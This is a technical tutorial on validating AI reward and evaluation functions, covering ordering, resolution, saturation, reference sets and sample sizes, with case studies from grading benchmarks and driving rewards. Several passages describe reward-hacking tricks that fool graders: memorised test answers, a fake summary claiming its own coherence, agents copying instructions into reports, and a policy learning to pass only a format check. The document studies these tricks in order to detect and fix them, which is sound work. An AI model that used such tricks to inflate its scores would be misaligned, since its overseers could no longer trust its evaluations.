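# Validating reward and evaluation functions: correct ordering, resolution, saturation and agreement with independent judgements

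## What reward and evaluation functions do, and what it means to validate one

A reward function or evaluation function is a rule that assigns a number to a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a whole conversation. Here the number is called the score, and whatever produces it is called the grader. Developers of AI systems use scores to train a model to produce higher-scoring work, to select the highest-scoring of several generated answers, or to rank systems by their average score over many tasks. People tend to call the grader a reward function when they train on the score and an evaluation function when they report it.

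The score stands in for true quality, which is how good the work is by the standard the score should track. Judging true quality directly is usually slow and expensive because it takes experts. Validating a grader means checking, before relying on it, how well its scores follow true quality. OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a grading tool that the company is now retiring, describes the simplest form of this check, which is to score three answers that human experts have ranked and see whether the scores put them in the same order.

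### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a formula over things a computer can measure, such as running time or points in a game. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives examples for AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise their score. A developer who wants a fast program uses its negative running time in milliseconds as the score, because AlphaEvolve maximizes the score. For a program that plays matches, Google Cloud suggests the number of matches won plus a weight times the share of possible points scored. The weight is below 1 so that points always add less to the score than another win would.

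A formula measures only what its author put into it, which may include things the author did not care about. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared how two language-model judges and a hand-written reward ranked pairs of landers in a simulated landing task. The judges always agreed with the reward when one lander had crashed and the other had not, but only 62–66% of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to the reward, which encodes details outside the stated goal.

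A test suite runs a program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that such graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they also reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. In Anthropic's example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the bugs and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%. Because both changes were made at once, the 53-point increase cannot be attributed to the grader alone.

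The third kind, a reward model, is a neural network that learns its scores from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the network so that the preferred answer tends to score higher. The usual method assumes that the chance of answer $y$ beating answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

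Training a reward network on recorded preferences assumes that the preferences reflect an unknown true reward and that the network is a proxy for it, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Developers then train a language model to maximise the proxy. Nobody wrote down the proxy's rules, so developers can't find its mistakes by reading them.

The last kind is a general language model with written grading instructions, often called a rubric. One of OpenAI's sample rubrics awards 1 for an exact match with a reference answer, 0.5 for a somewhat similar meaning and 0 otherwise. A model with a rubric can grade essays and other open-ended tasks where no formula or test exists. But according to Anthropic, the same answer can get different scores on different runs, and someone has to calibrate the model against human graders. Human graders remain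 the standard of comparison, but they are too slow and expensive to score every output. Developers also combine the kinds, for example by adding a rubric score to a test result.

### A running example

In this invented example, the task is to make a program faster without breaking it. An expert has graded seven solutions from 0 to 5, and we treat these grades as the true quality. The grader runs visible tests, measures speed and gives a score out of 100. It awards full marks for speed once a solution is five times as fast as the original. When it grades the same solution repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points.

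| Solution | What it does | Expert grade (0–5) | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Empty | 0 | 10 |
| S2 | Fails half the inputs | 1 | 25 |
| S3 | Correct but slow | 2 | 60 |
| S4 | Correct, twice as fast | 3 | 75 |
| S5 | Correct, five times as fast | 4 | 100 |
| S6 | Correct, ten times as fast | 5 | 100 |
| S7 | Contains only memorised answers to the visible tests | 0 | 90 |

Pairwise accuracy is the most common summary of how well a grader orders such a set. It is the share of pairs with a known order that the grader puts in that order. Seven solutions make 21 pairs, but S1 and S7 have the same grade, so their pair has no right order and 20 pairs remain. Among S1 to S6, the grader gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and ties S5 with S6. It correctly places S7 below S5 and S6 but wrongly places it above S2, S3 and S4. In total, 16 pairs are correct, 3 are wrong and 1 is tied, so the pairwise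 accuracy is 16/20, or 80%. A grader that guessed at random, without ties, would average 50%.

The tie counts as a failure here because Razin and colleagues' definition requires the score difference to have the same sign as the quality difference, and zero is neither positive nor negative. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* gives half credit for a tie, which would bring the example to 82.5%. How ties are counted can matter much more with real graders. In the landing task, the stronger of the two judges gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so half of the pairs it was compared on were ties. Its scores were less accurate than the weaker judge's, although it did better than the weaker judge when asked to rank the same descriptions.

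Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) when quality has only two levels, correct and incorrect. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, which is pairwise accuracy over pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A rank correlation measures how closely two whole orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed).

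None of these numbers shows where the errors are. In the example, all three wrong pairs involve S7. A grader with three wrong pairs scattered among honest solutions would also get 80% but would need a different fix.

### Four properties that come apart

A grader is monotonic if a solution of higher true quality always gets a higher score. Its resolution is the smallest difference in true quality that its scores reliably reflect. A grader is saturated when it can no longer tell the best systems apart because their scores are near the maximum. Agreement is how closely the score matches an independent judgement, meaning one whose errors do not come from the same source as the grader's.

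The term resolution comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Resolution can depend on noise and on the value of the quantity being measured, according to the field's standard vocabulary (JCGM, *4.14 resolution*). So a grader may separate poor solutions well but good ones badly, as the grader in the running example does with S5 and S6.

It is tempting to treat these as four views of a single virtue, but a grader can have any of them without the rest. Consider four other graders for the speed-up task:

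- One gives average scores that climb from 50.0 for grade 0 to 50.5 for grade 5, with the same 4 points of noise. On average it is perfectly monotonic. A single score from it reveals almost nothing, and its agreement with the expert on any one pair is little better than a coin toss.
- Another reports the running time of working programs in milliseconds, and its author forgot the minus sign. It resolves tiny differences in speed and has no ceiling, yet it puts every pair in the wrong order.
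- A third gives 100 to everything. It is saturated, and nothing else.
- The last one checks whether a program gives correct results on hidden inputs. It agrees every time with an expert who answers the same yes-or-no question. But S3, S4, S5 and S6 all pass, so it is neither monotonic in quality nor able to show a tenfold difference in speed. If the best current system passes on 40% of tasks, it is not saturated either.

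### What each use demands

Picking the best of several answers depends only on the order near the top. Given all seven solutions, the example's grader picks S5 or S6, so S7's high score does no harm. If S5 and S6 are removed, the grader picks the worthless S7 instead.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives the exact chance of picking a correct answer from $K$ independent candidates when scores are whole numbers. Let $w_s$ be the share of correct answers among those with score $s$, and $Q_s$ the probability that a candidate scores $s$ or less. Then

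$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_s w_s \left(Q_s^K - Q_{s-1}^K\right)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the highest score among the candidates is exactly $s$. As $K$ grows, the sum approaches the share of correct answers among answers with the highest score that ever occurs, and answers with lower scores stop affecting it.

Suppose half of all candidates get a low score, and 10% of these are correct; 40% get a middle score, and 90% of these are correct; and 10% get a high score, and half of these are correct. A candidate picked at random is correct 46% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of four raises this to 71%, but picking the highest-scoring of 32 lowers it to 51%, because the pick then nearly always comes from the high-scoring group. This is why the paper calls the AUROC insufficient for judging a selector.

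*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same limit and shows how often selection can miss a correct answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small language model produced at least one correct answer among its samples for 98% of problems. The accuracy of majority voting, which in effect scores an answer by its popularity, stayed near 43%.

Training needs the right order too, and it also needs distance between the scores. The model in training, called the policy, produces a group of outputs for each task. In the common method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each output gets an advantage

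$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ the group's mean and $\hat{\sigma}$ the group's standard deviation. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all scores in a group are equal, the group teaches the policy nothing. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, met this problem with a small model that at first solved 0.08% of grade-school maths problems. With eight attempts per problem, 99.4% of groups were wrong throughout and gave no signal, however accurate the grader. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups became useful.

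Razin and colleagues prove more generally that even a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy can make training arbitrarily slow if it barely separates the outputs the policy is likely to produce. OpenAI accordingly recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail mark, and Google Cloud warns that coarse scores create plateaus, where a near miss scores the same as a poor solution.

When ranking systems, average scores matter more than single scores. The effect of random errors on an average shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and a grader that is equally lenient towards every system doesn't change their order. Errors that favour one system do the harm, and they can come from missing scores as well as wrong ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for its evaluation software, Inspect, treats a grading model as a measuring instrument that can fail to give a reading. In its example,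 one of four answers is correct, one is incorrect, one causes a scoring error and one gets an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, computed from only the correct and incorrect answers. If a grader failed mostly on one system's long answers, that system's average would be based on an easier or harder selection of tasks than its rival's.

### Order, distance and fitness for a use

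Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, drew the distinction that underlies these demands. On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers has meaning, while on an interval scale the distances between them do too. According to Narens (1981), any strictly increasing transformation of an ordinal scale is as good as the original, but an interval scale allows only multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Picking the highest score works on either scale, but comparing averages requires an interval scale. Suppose system A produces S3 and S4 and system B produces S2 and S5. A has the higher average score, 67.5 to 62.5. Squaring every score and dividing by 100 keeps the solutions in the same order, but B then has the higher average, 53.1 to 46.1. If the scores are only ordinal, neither result is more correct than the other.

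Statisticians still disagree about how much this matters in practice, and many researchers average ordinal ratings on the assumption that the steps between ratings are roughly equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data, that this can reverse estimated effects, and that more data will not fix the problem.

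Language-model graders can also change their scores when only the scoring range changes. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varied a grader's numerical range and then converted the results to a common scale. One shifted range lowered the result on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, by 7.5 points. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, 28% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points when the grader used a range from 0 to 1 instead of a five-point scale.

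Hou tested whether a grader can suit one use and fail another. The grader checked answers to maths problems, and Hou reversed a random 10% of its verdicts. Using the altered grader to pick the best of 32 answers gave 53% accuracy, compared with 77% for the intact grader and 21% without selection, so selection kept 57% of the gain achieved with the intact grader. Training with the altered grader kept 91% of the gain in one run and 106% in the other, which is no measurable loss.

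The reason lies in the scale. Let $\eta$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the grader reverses its verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected score is

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

If a grader gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, correct answers average a reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. On average, this multiplies the true rewards of 1 and 0 by 0.8 and adds 0.1. An interval scale allows both changes, and the GRPO formula cancels them. The errors also add scatter, which averages out over many groups. Selecting the highest-scoring answer to a single problem has no such averaging. On a hard problem where one answer in 32 is correct, about three wrong answers will pass by accident, and the correct one will be selected only about a quarter of the time.

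Systematic error in the grader undermined both selection and training. When Hou replaced the grader with one that checked only the format of the answer, selection gained essentially nothing and training kept 30% and 16% of its gain. By then the policy had learned to pass the format check 97% of the time, so its score from that grader was almost perfect.

The study is small. It used a one-billion-parameter model and easy problems, with two runs for each corrupted grader and one for the intact grader. Its random reversals are also milder than the errors of most real graders, which tend to fail repeatedly on the same answers. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, were each marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

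## Reference sets: solutions whose quality is already known

Hou could measure how much harm a faulty grader did because every maths problem came with a known answer. Most tasks have no answer key, so a developer first needs a reference set, meaning solutions whose quality, or at least whose order, the developer knows without consulting the grader. The seven solutions in the running example form such a set, and we assumed that an expert had graded them. Developers also use cheaper sources of known quality, and each source reveals only some of a grader's faults.

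### Anchors at the two ends

For some solutions, we know the correct score without judging them. An empty submission or an unedited template should score zero, and a solution that the task's author wrote and checked should get full marks. In the running example, the empty submission S1 scores 10, so the grader awards 10 unearned points.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, uses programs of known quality to filter its tests. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. Another agent wrote most of the 248,853 tests by running the original programs and recording what they did. The benchmark keeps a test only if the original program passes it on every run and a dummy program fails it. The first condition removes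 tests whose outcome varies by chance, and the second removes tests that almost anything would pass. One rejected kind of test requests a program's help text and checks only that the program exits without an error.

When the agent wrote tests without quality controls, the dummy passed 18.5% of a task's tests on average. Automatically flagging weak tests and making the agent revise them cut this to 3.7%. Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests that the dummy could still pass, which affected 24 tasks. Four frontier models scored 20–30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests. Their ranking stayed the same, but a model trained on the share of original tests passed would have been rewarded partly for passing tests that even the dummy passed.

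This filter guarantees that the original program scores 100% and the dummy 0%, so neither score is evidence that the finished grader works. These anchors also don't show how accurately the grader scores programs in between. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests a program passes does not reliably track how much of its functionality works. Duplicate tests are one possible reason, since they reward the same behaviour several times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks with the same design, removes duplicate tests.

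Anchors are more informative when nobody has used them to build the grader. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed graders for agents that operate office software. They examined 38 tasks from their own company, Scale AI, which produces training tasks for AI agents, and some from a public benchmark, OSWorld 2.0. Blank templates and unedited original files could score over 80%, which they attribute partly to weak checks that a file exists. For example, if eight of ten equally weighted checks concern things already in the template, an agent that does nothing gets 80%. They do not report how many tasks had this fault. The fault also changes what the other scores mean. If doing nothing earns 80% and the reference solution earns 100%, an agent that scores 90% has covered only half the distance between them.

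A reference solution can also expose faults in the evaluation. A language-model judge gave a known-perfect financial memo a score of only 0.5 because the software that prepared the memo for the judge had dropped its charts. Adding a vision model to process the charts raised the memo's score to 0.98.

A full score for the reference solution is much weaker evidence. The team generated 603 grading programs, and all of them gave the reference answer 1.0. It then corrupted the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it 1.0. The other 13 caught the error in one item, but the weighted average diluted it, so the total fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. Those 13 graders would count as correct under pairwise accuracy, although a drop of 0.4% would not help anyone who relies on the document.

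### Damaged copies and ladders

Damaging a copy of a good solution, as in the corrupted documents, is a general way to make pairs with one clear winner, the original. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests language-model judges in several languages this way, without paying annotators. The labels are correct only if the damage always lowers quality, and deleting a sentence from a rambling answer might improve it. The benchmark also shows each pair to the judge in both orders, which reveals whether the judge favours the answer it sees first.

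A pair of solutions shows which one is better, but not by how much. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, note that it also doesn't show whether either solution is good. A ladder ranks several versions of a solution, each more damaged than the last. For example, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, expect a text with 20% cut off to score below the same text with 10% cut off.

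Because the tester chooses the damage, a failure also points to its cause. He et al. tested MAUVE, a metric for open-ended writing that uses a language model to represent text, by replacing ten consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) with random ones at the start, middle or end of a text. With GPT-2 as the language model, the score fell by 1.3% for damage at the start, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. With RoBERTa, it fell by about 90% or more in every position. MAUVE uses the representation of the last token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text, so earlier damage had little effect on the score, a fault that a single correlation with human ratings would not have located.

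Language models can also write the degraded texts. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) told models to rewrite reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. The paper uses only six levels because neighbouring levels are hard to describe without overlap. A text written to level 3 may not be worse than one written to level 2, so the order of these rewrites is less certain than the order of a document and its corrupted copy.

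The choice of damage can also determine which grader looks best. For example, a grader that rewards length will score every truncated text lower. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) warns that some kinds of damage favour particular metrics by design, and samples several kinds at random.

### Worthless solutions that look good

S7, the program with memorised answers, belongs in the reference set because a poor solution that attempted the task would not have exposed the grader's most serious mistake. To make a solution like S7, a tester looks for the easiest way to score well without doing the task.

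He et al. tested UniEval, a metric that asks a language model whether a summary is good and turns the probability of "yes" into a score. They submitted a fake summary that contained only the claim that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. It scored 0.905, while real summaries averaged 0.864. UniEval's developers had trained it on constructed good and bad examples, but this evidently did not protect it from a new kind of bad example. ROUGE-L, an older metric that counts overlapping words, correctly scored the fake lower, at 0.126 compared with 0.286 for the real summaries.

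Shi and colleagues describe similar tricks in office tasks. If a grader searches a file for the right numbers, an agent can list the numbers without building the table. If the grader measures overlap with expected phrases, an agent can copy the instructions into its report. A high score for even one such submission proves that the grader has a loophole, while low scores rule out only the tricks that somebody tried.

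### Expert grades: ProofBench

None of these methods supplies work of middling quality, with the mixture of good ideas and gaps that models actually produce. Someone has to grade real outputs to get it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a set of 435 graded proofs for 145 problems from six mathematics competitions between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Five experts with experience of the Putnam competition or national olympiads graded the proofs from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale.

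Before the experts graded the proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro used each problem's reference solutions to write a marking scheme. For one problem from the 2025 USA olympiad, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps, but caps the total at 5 if the final lemma is flawed. The experts used the schemes as guides and could give full credit for a different valid proof. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one expert, the grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts settled disagreements by discussion.

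The experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality, which leaves about 20 problems with weaker schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a third of the proofs. If an automatic grader uses the same scheme as the experts, an error in the scheme can lead both to the same wrong grade, which would count as agreement.

### Choosing the solutions

A reference set should cover the whole range of quality, but the top matters most because selection depends on it. Without S5 and S6, the grader in the running example would order every honest solution correctly, and its ceiling would go unnoticed. ProofBench has few solutions of high quality, since even the best of its three models scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of problems. Human reference solutions can fill this gap, but they may look unlike anything a model writes.

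A reference set also needs more than one kind of good solution. Shi and colleagues describe an OSWorld 2.0 task in which an agent has to schedule a meeting. If the agent succeeds in a slightly different way from the one the grader expects, it scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried. A set built from one reference solution and damaged copies of it can't reveal this fault, because its only good solution is the one the grader expects.

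For training, the most relevant solutions are on-policy outputs, which are sampled from the model that will be trained, because different models make different mistakes. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) examined news summaries from BART, a language model trained on a collection of very short summaries, and found that 60% of its errors introduced content from outside the article. Models trained on other collections made substantially different errors.

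On-policy outputs alone are rarely enough. Hou's small model, for example, began with almost no correct answers. Good solutions have to come from elsewhere at first, and the set needs renewing as the model improves. Kharyal and colleagues build this renewal into their method for simulated robots, in which people rate the agent's recent behaviour during training. The rating scale starts with fine distinctions among poor attempts. These later merge into a single low class, and a new class is added when the agent's performance exceeds the old range.

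Rare errors are hard to collect by random sampling alone. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) needed examples of translations with invented or omitted content, which strong systems seldom produce. They combined a random sample of translations with ones that existing error detectors rated as suspicious or worst. This finds more errors, but the selected translations over-represent errors that those detectors already catch. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how often errors occur in normal use.

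### Keeping part of the set unseen

Developers usually adjust a grader after seeing where it fails on a reference set, and each adjustment makes that set less useful as a test. Ma and colleagues chose their grader, ProofGrader, by comparing many configurations on expert-graded proofs. Six models and four kinds of background material give 24 configurations, not counting changes to the instructions or the number of runs.

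When a developer tests many graders on a reference set and keeps the best, that grader's measured accuracy tends to be higher than its true accuracy. Suppose 20 graders all have a true pairwise accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 200 pairs. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 85% on average by luck. The gain is smaller, though not zero, when the graders make the same mistakes, as similar graders tend to do. To correct for this, the developer can set aside part of the reference set during tuning and use it only once, at the end. All solutions to the same task should stay on the same side of the split, because a marking scheme tuned on one of them has already been fitted to the others.

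### When experts cannot order two solutions

In the running example, S1 and S7 have the same grade, so we dropped their pair. Dale and colleagues do the same with translations and count only pairs with different labels. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) instead keeps tied pairs and counts the judge as correct only if it also gives a tie. Under this rule, the example's grader gets 16 of 21 pairs right, or 76%, instead of 80%. The additional failure is informative because the grader scores two worthless programs 80 points apart. But the rule is harsh on graders with fine-grained scores, which almost never give two solutions exactly the same score. Such a grader needs a margin within which its scores count as equal, and the developer should fix that margin in advance.

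Small differences between expert grades may be unreliable too. In ProofBench, a second expert could easily reverse the order of two proofs graded 4 and 5. A cautious developer might therefore count only pairs at least two grades apart. In the running example, this leaves 14 pairs, of which the grader orders 12 correctly. Its accuracy rises to 86%, but only because the rule excludes the close pairs, including S5 and S6, which the grader had tied. Developers should therefore report the minimum gap along with the accuracy, and compare two graders only when the same minimum applies to both.

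Identical copies of an output are equal in quality, so no expert is needed to establish that they should tie. Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three copies of the same output, and it scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

### How many pairs are enough

If a grader orders a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the usual approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

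At 80% accuracy on 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.028 and the 95% interval is plus or minus 5.5 points, or roughly 74% to 86%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs, and narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points takes about 1,540 pairs.

To compare two graders, a developer should test both on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree reveal a difference in accuracy. Suppose the first grader gets 85% of 200 pairs right, the second gets 80%, and they disagree on 30. The first is right on 20 of those 30 and the second on 10. The difference in accuracy is 5 points, plus or minus 5.3, so these 200 pairs can't establish which grader is better.

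These calculations assume independent pairs, and most reference sets don't have them. Twenty-one solutions to one task make 210 pairs, but each solution appears in 20 of them, and one badly misjudged solution can spoil all 20. The running example shows this on a small scale: without S7, the grader's accuracy would be 93% instead of 80%. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the grader's results on two pairs that share a solution. All the pairs from $n$ solutions, $N$ in number, are then worth about

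$$\frac{N}{1 + 2(n-2)\rho}$$

independent pairs. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 210 pairs are worth about 44, and the interval at 80% accuracy widens to plus or minus 12 points. Experts who can afford to grade more solutions should therefore spread them over many tasks instead of multiplying the pairs within a few.

An evaluation function can also misgrade several solutions to the same task for the same reason. ProofBench has 435 proofs but only 145 problems, and a misleading marking scheme could affect the grades of all three proofs of a problem. To allow for this, the developer can draw whole tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the original set, and then recalculate the accuracy. The developer repeats this a thousand times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

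### Whether artificial faults are too easy

Damaged copies take almost no effort to produce, but a grader may spot deliberate damage more easily than the mistakes models make. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* found that the corruptions in synthetic training data did not match the errors of real summarisation systems, and that detectors trained on those corruptions did poorly on the real errors. Dale and colleagues compared error detectors on natural translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that results on the disturbed model's output probably don't carry over to natural errors.

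Eigler and colleagues measured how far results carry over to human judgements. They ranked automatic metrics by how well each followed the six levels of damage, then by how well each followed human judgements, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in some question-answering tests but was between 0.28 and 0.49 for translation from English to Czech. For summarisation, with examples in the instructions, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 depending on which model was used to damage the text. At the low end of that range, a developer would learn almost nothing from the damage test about which summarisation metric best agrees with people.

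A useless signal can look excellent if the reference solutions fail in different ways from real ones. *GAUGE* (2026) tests ways of grading customer-service agents. Frontier models were all too competent to serve as known bad agents, so the study ran one model in 12 configurations of known quality, some of which cut off the model's messages or ended its work early. A simple check of whether the agent had finished correlated well with the known quality (0.87). But the check failed on agents from six providers in normal operation, where in 96.5% of failures the agent finished normally but with the wrong result.

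The most direct comparison comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) gave twelve language models circuit descriptions to review. It tested the same designs with bugs that models had written by mistake and with artificial bugs, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). The 504 verdicts in each group come from twelve models reading the same 42 designs, so they amount to fewer than 504 independent tests. Still, ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than artificial ones. The reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both conditions. This error was much more common than missing a bug, and testing only on artificial bugs would not have revealed it.

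Labels for real errors need checking as well. *RTLReviewBench* used simulations to decide which designs were faulty. Before those simulations were audited, most reviewers appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one model, which the paper attributes to faults in the simulations.

The objection therefore limits what a good result on artificial faults can show, but a bad result still counts against the grader. If real errors are harder to detect, a grader that misses a corrupted headline number, as 25 of the 38 graders at Scale AI did, is unlikely to do better on them. Developers should report accuracy on natural outputs, and damaged copies are best reserved for finding out why a grader fails.

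## Monotonicity: whether better work gets a higher score

Once a developer has a reference set, the basic check is whether scores rise with quality. Let $q(x)$ be the true quality of solution $x$ and $s(x)$ its score. A grader is strictly monotonic if, for every pair of solutions,

$$q(x) > q(y) \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) > s(y)$$

Weak monotonicity replaces the last inequality sign with $\geq$. The grader may give two solutions of different quality the same score, but it may never score the worse one higher. A grader that gives 100 to everything is weakly monotonic, so anyone who checks only the weak form should also count the ties.

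A grader is monotonic on average if the mean score of solutions at each quality level rises with the level. Averaging many gradings of one solution removes only random noise, but averaging over different solutions of the same quality can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the grade 0 programs in a reference set for the running example were ten empty programs that score 10 and one copy of S7, the program with memorised answers, which scores 90. The mean score for grade 0 would be about 17, below the 25 points of S2 at grade 1. The grader would pass the test for monotonicity on average, but a model in training could still learn to write programs like S7.

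Finally, a grader can be monotonic within a range. The example's grader is strictly monotonic from grade 1 to grade 4, where the scores are 25, 60, 75 and 100. Someone who selects by score needs the range to be defined by scores rather than grades, because S7 has a grade of 0 and still scores among the good programs.

Different uses need different forms:

- To discard everything below a threshold, weak monotonicity is enough, as long as the threshold doesn't fall on a tie between good and bad work.
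- Picking the best of several answers requires that no poor answer outscore the best one available.
- Training can work with monotonicity on average, as Hou's randomly reversed verdicts showed, but only if the errors don't favour a kind of output that the policy can learn to produce.
- Ranking systems requires the right order of average scores. Even strict monotonicity for single solutions doesn't guarantee this.

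### Three violations with one cause

In the running example, all three reversed pairs involve S7, which outscores S2, S3 and S4. The tie between S5 and S6 violates strict monotonicity but not weak monotonicity, so without S7 the grader would be weakly monotonic.

If a model generates only S2, S3, S4 and S7, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring one gets the worthless S7, although the grader's overall pairwise accuracy is 80%. Within this group, the grader misorders three of the six pairs, so its accuracy is only 50%. Grading the programs again won't help, because S7 leads S4 by 15 points and, with a standard deviation of 4 points per grading, would still score higher more than 99% of the time.

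How often this happens depends on the model. S7 wins only four of the 35 possible groups of four from the seven solutions, because it loses to S5 and S6. A weaker model that never makes a program five times as fast produces no S5 or S6, so S7 wins every group in which it appears. A single figure for the whole reference set, whether pairwise accuracy or one of the coefficients in the next section, can't show this difference.

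### A crash compared with a parked car

A single pair of outcomes can expose a serious fault in a reward function if everyone agrees which outcome is better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used such a pair to test published reward functions for training self-driving cars, mostly in simulators. They collected 19 papers and studied 10 in detail. Only one of the 10 described its task completely, so they usually got help from the original researchers.

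Knox and colleagues estimated the return, meaning the sum of all rewards from start to finish, for a car that stays parked and for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination. The parked car is the better outcome, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher return. They could not test the tenth paper's reward function because a collision appeared to be impossible in its task.

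The reward function from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points when the car has left its lane completely, and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes after 500 metres gets

$$500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501$$

and a parked car gets 0. By this calculation, wrecking the car costs as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress.

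Larger penalties failed too. A system called CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting another vehicle, but a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second. In another paper, the parked car ends with about −3,711 points because it never reaches the desired speed, while the crashed car ends with 175.

Knox and colleagues had to assume some details, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave no length. They also summed rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training. The margins are wide enough that other reasonable assumptions would probably give the same order. One of the seven failures matters less because it came from a racing video game, which they agree should not have to meet real safety standards.

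All nine reward functions ranked a completed drive above a crash, so a car that can finish its trip still gains by finishing. The wrong order matters when the car might not finish safely, which is when a careful driver would stay at home. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. The fault may have survived this process because a car that completes most of its trips looks satisfactory.

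Trained systems can also supply new test pairs. Knox and colleagues suggest that when a system behaves badly, the developer should estimate the return of the recorded run, change the run just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and estimate the return again. For example, an agent may drive in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. If the circling run gets the higher return, the pair is reversed and the reward function is encouraging the circling.

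### Indifference points

Two reward functions passed the test with the parked car. Knox and colleagues then used a stricter test, which depends on the distances between returns as well as their order. Suppose a car that sets out completes its trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Let $G_s$, $G_p$ and $G_c$ be the returns for success, parking and crashing. At the indifference point, setting out has the same expected return as staying parked:

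$$G_p = p\,G_s + (1-p)\,G_c$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_p - G_c}{G_s - G_c} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_p - G_c}{G_s - G_p}$$

The second expression is the number of successful trips per crash at which driving is exactly as good as parking. The crashed trip adds half a route, so for a route of length $L$ the distance per collision is

$$D = L\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

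The ratio compares how much worse crashing is than parking with how much better success is than parking. The test therefore checks whether the returns form an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

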